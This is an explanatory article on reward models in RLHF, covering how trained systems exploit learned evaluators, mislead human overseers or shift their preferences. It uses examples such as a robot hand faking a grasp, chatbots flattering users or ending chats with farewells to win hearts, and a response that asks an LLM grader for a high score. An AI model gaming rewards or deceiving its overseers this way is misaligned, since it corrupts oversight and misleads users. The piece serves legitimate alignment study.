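# Exploiting a learned model of the overseer versus manipulating the overseer directly

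## How a learned evaluator stands in for a human overseer

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots and recommender systems, to produce outputs that people approve of. They usually use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward. When nobody can write a formula for a good output, the reward has to come from human judgement. People cannot judge every trial, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements, and that model does most of the scoring. The system being trained can then earn an undeserved high score in two ways. It can find outputs that the second model overrates and that people would reject if they looked, or it can mislead people or change what they like so that they really do approve.

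The overseer is the person or group whose feedback trains or scores the system, whether paid annotators or ordinary users. The policy is the system in training, treated as a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. The learned evaluator is the model that predicts the overseer's judgement. Researchers who work on language models usually call it a reward model.

### Why people cannot score every output

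Reinforcement learning runs through trials faster than a human can judge them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which popularized the method in its present form, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the researchers called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. Instead, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. A model fitted to those comparisons then rewarded the agent, and human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

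Labels cost more for language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries, using two million episodes of one input and one output each, and 60,000 human comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human preference label, as of 2026, at around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten. At a dollar per label, having people judge every episode would cost two million dollars for one run of a model that is tiny by current standards, and training would have to pause after every batch to wait for their judgements. A label from an AI model costs less than a cent, and developers now use such labels for much of the work, but they are still a model's guesses at what a person would prefer.

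### From comparisons to scores

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare outputs, developers fit an evaluator to the comparisons, and an algorithm then optimizes the policy against the evaluator.

To collect comparisons, developers sample two or more outputs for the same prompt and ask people which is best. They avoid asking for grades because people are bad at giving them; Ziegler and colleagues found early on that their judges struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On summaries, they agreed with the hired labelers only 46% of the time.

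The evaluator is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number where the old one predicted the next word. To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the evaluator gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which means the evaluator predicts that 73 judges in 100 would pick A. The developers then compare this prediction with a real judge's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to that choice, so it is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Training shifts the scores a little to reduce the penalty, and over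 thousands of comparisons the predicted choices come to fit the real ones as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference between them counts. A score therefore means something only when compared with the score of another output for the same prompt. The difference measures how reliably people choose one output over the other, not how much better it is. A trivial flaw that nearly every judge notices will therefore affect the difference more than a grave error that most judges miss. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which accounts for occasional slips but not for mistakes that most judges share.

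### Optimizing the policy, with a brake

People take no part in the last step. The policy produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. But the evaluator learned from the starting model's outputs, so its scores are most reliable for similar text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a policy may drift too far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without really improving.

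The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained policy produces output x, Q(x) is the probability that the starting model produces it, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the starting model would hardly ever produce. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the result from outputs that the policy generates.

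Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty, β · ln(P(x) / Q(x)), from the score of each output x, where P(x) is the probability that the policy writes x, Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does, and β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the policy writes a summary one time in ten, and the starting model would have written it one time in a thousand. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the summary loses 0.46 points, and the policy will keep writing it that often only if the evaluator's score makes up for the loss. They added the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the evaluator is valid, and partly to keep the text coherent, since in some tasks they had asked people to judge only style.

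Most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind as of 2026, according to Lambert. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction, so it penalizes a step toward better answers as much as an equally long step toward exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. With enough optimization, true quality can stop rising while the score still climbs, which researchers call overoptimization.

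### Three scores for one output

The true worth (V) of a program that a chatbot writes on request is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, such as whether it works on every input it should handle. Human judgement (H) is the score the overseer gives the program with the time and information available, perhaps after ten minutes of reading and a few quick tests. The model score (M) is the number the learned evaluator assigns. All three can differ, and during training the policy receives only M.

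Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use the same three quantities, calling V the oracle reward, H the human reward and M the proxy reward. The three differ in how much work they take to obtain. Establishing V takes experts with no time limit, often several per item, so developers can't use it for large-scale training or even large-scale testing. H takes one person working under a time limit, which is practical when developers test a model but not when they optimize it. Only M is practical to compute millions of times.

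M approximates V only through H. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that developers train the reward model on human approval and have no record of what was desirable. If judges regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an evaluator that scores the confident answer higher is correct by the standard of its training. More comparisons from the same judges would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

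### Frozen and refreshed evaluators

Developers can fit the evaluator once and leave it unchanged for the rest of training (a frozen evaluator), or they can keep retraining it on new human feedback about the current policy's outputs (a refreshed evaluator).

Christiano and colleagues compared collecting human comparisons throughout the agent's training with collecting them only at the beginning. With only early comparisons, the evaluator captured just part of the task, and the agent optimized that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback should generally continue throughout training.

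Ziegler and colleagues found more mixed results. In their summarization task, they refreshed the evaluator 19 times during a run. On a set of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a frozen evaluator 71% of the time, and the latter policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. But when the task was to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or descriptive style, refreshing made almost no difference, with labelers splitting 50 to 50 on the first style and 52 to 48 on the second. The researchers suspect that such tasks need very little data.

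Commercial practice often falls between the two. Lambert describes a typical contract for comparison data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. When data arrives in batches like this, the evaluator stays frozen between periodic updates.

Refreshing the evaluator with new human ratings lets people see the strange outputs a policy has found and mark them down. But it also passes on to the new evaluator any effect the policy has had on those people's judgment. If an evaluator is frozen and scores single outputs, changes in the overseers' tastes can't affect its scores.

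### Annotators and users

Paid annotators follow written instructions, and many judge replies to prompts that someone else wrote. The policy usually has no information about who they are. One exception was an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, where the annotator held a conversation with the model and then chose between two possible replies. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because of the risk of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

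A user writes the prompt, reads the reply and may press a thumbs-up button. The conversation contains many clues about the user's opinions, mood and needs, so a policy can treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why companies want this feedback anyway: it is free, it fits their commercial interest in satisfied and active users, and it could help tailor answers to each person.

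User feedback is also sparse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply, and found one on about 0.1% of messages. For training, they assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Their evaluator estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula because users rarely see two replies side by side, which left no pairs to compare. The researchers combined this evaluator with two others trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and added a KL penalty, so a single policy was trained on the judgments of both users and annotators.

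### Recommender systems in the same terms

A recommender system, such as the one that fills a video feed, fits this description well. The learned evaluator is a model that predicts how likely a given person is to click on each item, and its prediction is M. The policy chooses what to show. In the simplest case, it shows the items with the highest predictions, placing a video with an 8% predicted chance of a click above one with a 5% chance. H, in a crude form, is whether the person clicks or scrolls past, and V is whether the video was worth their time. The click, or its absence, joins the data for the next round of fitting. Williams and colleagues describe repeated deployment and retraining, along with training on simulated users, as the standard regime for recommender systems. They think similar incentives will probably push chatbot makers the same way.

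A recommender picks from existing items, so it is less able than a chatbot to produce bizarre outputs that only a model would score highly, but it can influence people more because they keep using it. Someone's tastes may change after a month of watching what the system selected, and the next model then learns from clicks that reflect those changed tastes. An annotator who compares a few hundred summaries for a vendor is much less exposed to this kind of influence.

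When real people are involved, it can be hard to tell whether a high score came from a fault in the evaluator or from an effect on the person. Before Han and colleagues optimized anything for hearts, their evaluator's average scores for ten successive chatbot models correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts that users actually gave. They then trained policies against the evaluator, and in a live test the policy with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became noticeably more bubbly. Over-optimization led to replies that kept closing with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users of this chatbot often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so an evaluator could easily learn to associate farewells with hearts. A farewell in the middle of a conversation may have merely irritated people, in which case the evaluator was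 wrong to rate it highly, or it may have charmed them into leaving a heart they would not otherwise have given, in which case the evaluator was right. M could be the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

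## Three ways to earn approval that is not deserved

A misplaced farewell can get the same high model score whether the evaluator has misjudged people's reactions or the farewell has really charmed them. To tell such cases apart, start with the total error in the score, M − V, which is the amount by which the score exceeds the output's true worth. Human judgement divides that error into two parts:

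M − V = (M − H) + (H − V)

M − H is model error, the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the one the overseer would give. H − V is judgement error, the amount by which the overseer's score exceeds what the output deserves. The equation holds for any three numbers because H cancels out, so it explains nothing by itself, but it shows where a policy can gain points it has not earned. A policy that gains from model error is exploiting the evaluator, and the overseer would reject its outputs on seeing them. A policy that gains from judgement error is usually misleading the overseer, who holds a false belief about the output.

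Neither requires intent. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for the score, so a policy can learn to mislead people without planning to. The subtraction assumes that all three scores are on the same scale. A reward model's raw scores are not on the ten-point scale that people use, so with real systems researchers have to convert the scores first, or compare only which outputs each measure ranks highest.

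### Four answers to one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a medical study, and the chatbot could give any of four answers. The scores, out of ten, are invented.

Answer A is accurate and clear. Answer B is a thin summary full of headings and stock phrases, which the evaluator overrates, but any reader can see that the summary is poor. Answer C is beautifully written but includes a benefit that the study never found, and a reader with ten minutes can't detect the error. Answer D is mediocre. It omits the study's limitations and includes a rather persuasive claim that good summaries leave them out.

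| Answer | V | H | M | M − H | H − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| D, at first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D, after it shifts the reader's standards | 4 | 9 | 4 | −5 | 5 |

A frozen evaluator picks B, which has the highest model score. Suppose the developers then collect new ratings and refit the evaluator until it matches human judgement exactly. B drops to 3 and C wins with 9. The new ratings have removed the model error but not the judgement error, and the winning answer is slightly worse, with a true worth of 2 instead of 3. If somebody then checks the study and shows the reader that C's claim is false, C drops to 2 and A wins with 8.

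D has not mattered so far because its scores were accurate. But a reader persuaded by D's remark now gives it 9. If the developers refit the evaluator to that reader's ratings, D scores one point higher than A, even though everyone knows that C is false. A stays at 8 in this example, but a reader who has come to dislike caveats might well rate it lower.

### An overseer who changes

To include D, let H depend on the overseer's state, meaning their beliefs, tastes and standards. Write H₀ for the score the overseer would have given before the policy affected them, and H₁ for the score they give afterwards. The error now has three parts:

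M − V = (M − H₁) + (H₁ − H₀) + (H₀ − V)

After the developers refit the evaluator to the changed reader, D's model score is 9 and its error is 5. The evaluator predicts the changed reader correctly, so M − H₁ is zero. The original reader judged D correctly, so H₀ − V is also zero. All five points of error therefore come from H₁ − H₀, the change in the overseer. With the original frozen evaluator, D's model score stays at 4 despite the change.

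B and C get their high scores on the first rating. D scores 4 at first and benefits only through later ratings, so whether training favors answers like D depends on how those ratings feed back into training.

### A test for each

A thought experiment can define each failure, and in principle researchers could run all of them.

To test for exploitation of the evaluator, one can show the output to a fresh overseer, someone from the same pool of people who has never seen the policy's work, and give them the same time and information as the original overseer. If the evaluator's score is well above theirs, something other than the ordinary judgement of such people is raising it. B fails this test because the evaluator gives it a 9 and the fresh overseer gives it a 3. D would also fail once the evaluator had learned from overseers whose judgement had been changed. Asking the original overseer again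 separates the two cases, because that person still gives B a 3 but now gives D a 9.

The test for misleading the overseer is to give a fresh overseer full information. For a summary, that might mean the whole study, unlimited time and an expert to answer questions. If the score is lower than the one a fresh overseer gave without that help, the higher score depended on a false belief. C's score falls from 9 to 2. Nobody has full information in practice, so a real test can only show that the overseer lacked some fact that mattered.

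To test whether a policy has changed its overseers, researchers can ask the same people to rate unrelated items that the policy did not produce. A control group of similar people who never saw the policy's outputs should rate the same items, because tastes drift over weeks or months anyway. If the exposed group's ratings differ in a direction that favors the policy, the policy has changed them. The choice of items matters, because D's readers might rate recipes exactly as the control group does, and the change would show up only when both groups rated other writers' summaries, some with limitations and some without.

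### Cases that strain the definitions

In 2017, researchers trained a robot hand in simulation to grasp an object, using an evaluator fitted to people's choices between video clips. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its human evaluators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behavior, points out that people saw the scene from a single angle. A new judge with the same view would presumably have made the same mistake, and a second camera would have corrected it, so the hand misled the overseer.

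The researchers' remedy supports that reading. They added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which would have been pointless if people were already rejecting the clips and only the reward model was wrong. The training method kept asking for new comparisons as behavior improved, but more comparisons from the same angle would only have confirmed the error. DeepMind (2020) describes the case as one where a reward model fails to learn what the designer wants because the human feedback is inaccurate. The reward model was wrong about V, but apparently because it predicted H correctly.

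Flattery is harder to classify because it can work in any of the three ways. Suppose a chatbot calls a user's dull poem brilliant. If the user believes the praise and gives a thumbs-up that they would take back after hearing an editor's opinion, the chatbot has misled them. If months of praise have left the user unable to tolerate criticism from anyone, the chatbot has changed them. If the praise only embarrassed the user and the high score came from the learned evaluator alone, the chatbot has exploited the evaluator.

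The user may also know that the praise is empty and enjoy it anyway. Full information would not lower the rating, and nothing about the user has changed. H is above V because the designers wanted honest criticism and the user wanted a compliment. The three definitions do not cover this disagreement about what a good answer is, although it raises the policy's score just as a lie would. They also leave out passing moods. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) notes that people usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a recommender system may get more likes by making them emotional. If the mood fades before the next rating, the system may have done this without causing a false belief or a lasting change.

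Published descriptions of flattery often don't specify which of these cases they mean. For example, the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists a language model that becomes sycophantic because its preference model is "more partial to sycophancy than developers intended". This description compares M with V and leaves out H, so it fits all the cases above.

Persuasion by true arguments raises the opposite problem, because it counts as changing the overseer but is harmless. Suppose a chatbot convinces an annotator, with good evidence, that summaries should report a study's limitations. The annotator then rates careful summaries higher, including the chatbot's own. A control group would reveal the change, but the new ratings are closer to V than the old ones, so the approval is deserved. Changing the overseer earns undeserved approval only when it leaves H too high.

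That answer requires a V that the argument does not affect. If the argument is about what makes a summary good, the designers' standard may itself be in dispute. Ward and colleagues offer a way to judge the means of persuasion instead, citing a definition of manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. In the discussion below their post, one of them explains "covert" as roughly bypassing a person's rational deliberation. A true argument made openly does not do that. A reader objected that almost anything could appeal to the biases of the wrong person, which makes the boundary depend on who is listening. The objection matters most for arguments that are true but one-sided. The full-information test handles these better, because an overseer who would change their mind on hearing the other side is being misled, even if every sentence they read was true.

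### Trainers who grade on progress

People may also rate the same behavior differently because of what came before it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After each step, the worker moved a slider to respond with anything from punishment, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to praise and treats. The researchers recorded the response as a number from −50 to 50.

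They had scripted the dog's moves in advance. For the first two runs, one group of workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, another saw an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and another saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the last run, every group saw the detour. The researchers then compared ratings of its first step, which was identical for everyone:

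| Behavior in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. H therefore depended on the overseer's state, which the dog's earlier behavior had affected. A policy could exploit this by behaving badly and then improving. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems that maximized human feedback as a reward often fell into cycles of behavior that kept earning positive feedback.

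The workers' standards may not have changed. The researchers argue that trainers' feedback reflects how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose the green route is worth 1 point, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 8. The detour then earns 5 − 1 = 4 if the dog has been taking the green route and 5 − 8 = −3 if it has been taking the shortest safe route, although the trainer wants the same thing in both cases. If so, the mistake is to treat the feedback as a measure of the action's quality. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that treats feedback as a measure of improvement over the learner's usual behavior.

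Their account does not fit the numbers perfectly. A third "alright" run in a row was neither better nor worse than the one before, so it should have earned about zero, but workers gave it clearly negative ratings. Perhaps they were also comparing the dog with the ideal route, or losing patience. The control-group test could show whether workers had changed their standards or were commenting on progress. If workers who had seen a bad dog were also more generous to a different dog, their standards had probably slipped.

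### When a language model is the only judge

Some developers train a policy on the ratings of a language model alone. The definitions still work if H is the score that a person would have given with the same time and information. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a trick in which a model that knows a language model will grade its response writes that the response deserves a high score. If the trick works, it exploits the evaluator, even though it looks like an attempt to persuade an overseer, because a person would most likely ignore the plea or mark it down. If the policy instead invents a plausible citation that would fool a person as easily as the language model, M and H agree and both are too high. That counts as misleading the overseer, even though nobody holds the false belief until someone reads the answer.

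The same ambiguity affects experiments with simulated people. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from language models playing the part of users. The chatbots learned to influence their overseers if real people would have responded the same way, and otherwise learned to exploit a faulty imitation of them. The researchers argue that the simulated feedback is plausible for at least certain minorities of users. If so, the chatbots learned to influence those people, but it remains unclear whether the same is true for everyone else.

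### Gaming, tampering and overriding

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify these cases differently, by what the system did to the process that produces its reward. They call it reward gaming if the system exploited a mistake in the process, and reward tampering if it modified the process. A system that tampers meets its objective by changing the objective itself, instead of changing the world as it normally would.

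A system might tamper with the reward function, the feedback that trains it or the input it receives. Feedback tampering includes preventing the user from giving feedback and manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises the system's reward without benefiting the user. An example of input tampering is gluing a picture in front of a camera so that a task appears complete.

Under this scheme, exploiting the evaluator is clearly gaming and changing the overseer is clearly feedback tampering, but misleading the overseer could be either. A chatbot that lies about a study exploits the reader's ignorance without changing the reader's standards, which sounds like gaming. But it also manipulates the reader into giving bad feedback, which is part of the definition of tampering. The robot hand also comes close to input tampering because it blocked the camera's view, although it was fooling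 people rather than a reward function directly.

Williams and colleagues faced this problem when naming their results. They decided against "feedback tampering" because they thought the word suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in someone's preferences or values. They chose "feedback gaming" on the grounds that their chatbots exploited flaws in how users give feedback and left the users' standards alone. But they admit that the same behavior could be described mathematically as modifying the user's reward function, and elsewhere in the paper they say such behaviors can be thought of as expressions of feedback tampering. They also count as feedback gaming what Wen and colleagues call "U-Sophistry", in which a model convinces people that its wrong answers are right. Their term covers more than misleading the overseer, since it also applies to a chatbot that pleases users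 by encouraging a harmful habit.

Sources differ on how gaming relates to tampering. Everitt and Hutter treat them as separate. In a 2024 post, Anthropic described reward tampering, in which a model alters its own training process, as a particularly troubling form of the broader category it calls specification gaming. It compared this to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Under that definition, an employee who charms the boss into a raise would not be tampering, even if the effect on the boss were lasting.

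*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a human as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p, which includes the person's biases, turns those wants into actions. An AI system overrides R when it puts the person in a situation where their actions serve R badly. For example, an informative advertisement helps people get what they want, while a manipulative one gets them to buy something else. A naive system then infers from that purchase that they like what they bought.

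Overriding covers both misleading and changing the overseer, since an advertisement can override a buyer's reward function by deceiving them or by working on their impulses. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural baseline, so a system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward function. The definition is therefore a poor test for developers, because every system they have built would fail it.

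### Why behavior may not settle the label

An output's text seldom shows which failure produced it. The invented benefit in answer C would read the same if it had fooled only the evaluator and not the readers. Choosing a label requires knowing what the evaluator learned from and what the overseer believed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly argues that exploitation of a faulty reward during training can't be diagnosed without knowing which reward function the developers used. A model may cheat on a coding test because a faulty reward favored cheating, or because it was trained on documents about cheating.

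Whether an action counts as tampering also depends on facts outside the behavior. A later revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes a small grid world where an agent earns points by moving objects to a goal area. Stepping on one tile changes whether rocks earn or lose points. That step is physically like any other, and it counts as tampering only because the designers regard the tile as part of the reward function and never intended the agent to go there.

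With people, even a complete record of behavior may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone whose behavior changes after an AI system intervenes. The person may still be rational and now want something different. They may want what they always wanted, but the intervention has made them act against it. Or the intervention may have taken over their reasoning and, by coincidence, steered them toward what they now want. All three explanations predict exactly the same actions. The first two fit the reader who gives D a 9 equally well. That reader may really have come to prefer summaries without caveats, or D may have talked them out of their better judgement.

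Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any account of a person's wants has an alternative of similar complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and acts against their own wants. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has better cards. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such inferences rely on assumptions about what people want and how they reason, which observation alone can't supply.

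The tests above assume that people who have full information, or who have never interacted with the policy, are the better guide to what the overseer wants. A reader who is glad to have stopped caring about caveats might disagree. Ward and colleagues suggest that measuring manipulation may involve asking people about their meta-preferences, the preferences they would like to have. Their answers might reveal that a reader regrets what D did to them, but D may have changed those answers too.

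## Exploiting errors in the learned evaluator

Exploiting the evaluator is easier to study than influencing the overseer, because what the overseer wants is not in doubt. The problem is entirely the gap between M and H. This gap can do harm even if it averages zero, because training favors high-scoring outputs and so tends to favor those the evaluator overrates.

### Why a search for high scores finds errors

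The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one that the evaluator scores highest. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers of exactly equal quality, and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The winner is the answer with the largest error in its favor, which averages about 1.8 points. With 256 answers and the same evaluator, that error averages about 2.8 points, because the search has more errors to choose from.

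Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect for errors whose extremes are no more common than a bell curve's. The search adds at most √(2v · ln K) to the winner's expected overstatement, where K is the number of candidates and v measures the spread of the errors (for a bell curve, their variance). With v at 1, going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit from 2.4 points to 3.3. An error that inflates the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does not change which one wins.

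When answers differ in quality, a high score partly reflects quality and partly reflects noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the split when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The expected share due to quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. Higher scores still mean better answers on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

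A false cue is an error that repeats across prompts, so a policy can exploit it more widely than a lucky error that helps one answer to one prompt. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and an evaluator fitted to their choices may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then pad its answers everywhere, which raises M without adding anything people wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces everything people value to a single number and are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

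The evaluator's worst errors lie far from its training data. Suppose it learned from answers of up to 500 words, among which longer ones really were better. It has no evidence about 3,000-word answers and may extend the trend to them. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A harder search is more likely to select such outputs. Unfamiliar texts vastly outnumber familiar ones, so a few of them may mistakenly score higher than any good answer.

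### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking small changes in quality at many points in many training runs would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT language models, as the truth. This gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

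They then optimized a policy against each small evaluator, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and also scored its outputs with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the small evaluator's score kept rising.

To describe the curves, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed one law for each method:

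Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the evaluator and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers, n: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling is d − 0.25d². It peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero, which is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers.

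| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the answer that the learned evaluator scores highest out of six gives three quarters of the possible gain. The highest-scoring answer out of 22,000 is no better than the highest-scoring out of six, and the highest-scoring out of 24 million is no better than an answer picked at random.

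Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning fitted well except very close to the starting point, where it can't be right because it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization when the methods differ.

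The researchers link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Noise makes the coefficient a smaller than the rise in M would suggest, and they expect that b comes mostly from outputs outside the evaluator's training data. Larger evaluators had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

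The gold model is a stand-in for H, so the experiment measures the gap between M and that stand-in. It does not measure the gap between H and V, because it defines the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The gold model also stayed fixed, so no policy could change its standards.

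Even as a measure of M against H, the results may overstate how well M matches H. The gold model and the small evaluators were all built on GPT-3 networks and may share blind spots that people don't have. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas real judges often disagree. But the basic pattern of a rise followed by a fall doesn't depend on the exact coefficients, and later experiments have found it using correct answers to math problems instead of a gold model.

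### Limiting how far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. In their experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The strength of the penalty, β, matters a great deal because its effect is exponential. The policy that best trades score against KL divergence multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Suppose two outputs are equally good, but one is scored correctly and the other is overrated by 2 points. With β at 1, the overrated output's probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. With β at 0.5 the factor is about 55, and with β at 0.2 it is about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model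 Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, for the policy as a whole, the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially as developers loosen the penalty.

A penalty on KL divergence can fail even when the policy stays close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the starting model writes an output that the evaluator overrates by 1,000 points once in a million tries. A policy that writes it once in a hundred tries gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the starting model also writes an output overrated by a million points once in a trillion tries, a policy that writes that output once in 100,000 tries gains the same 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. With such "heavy-tailed" errors, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence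 shrinks toward zero and the typical output stays the same.

If extreme errors are much rarer ("light-tailed") and unrelated to quality, the result reverses, and loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit in Kwa and colleagues' model. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, making this kind of exploit very inefficient. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare outputs common more heavily. It proves that,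 for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the score can inflate.

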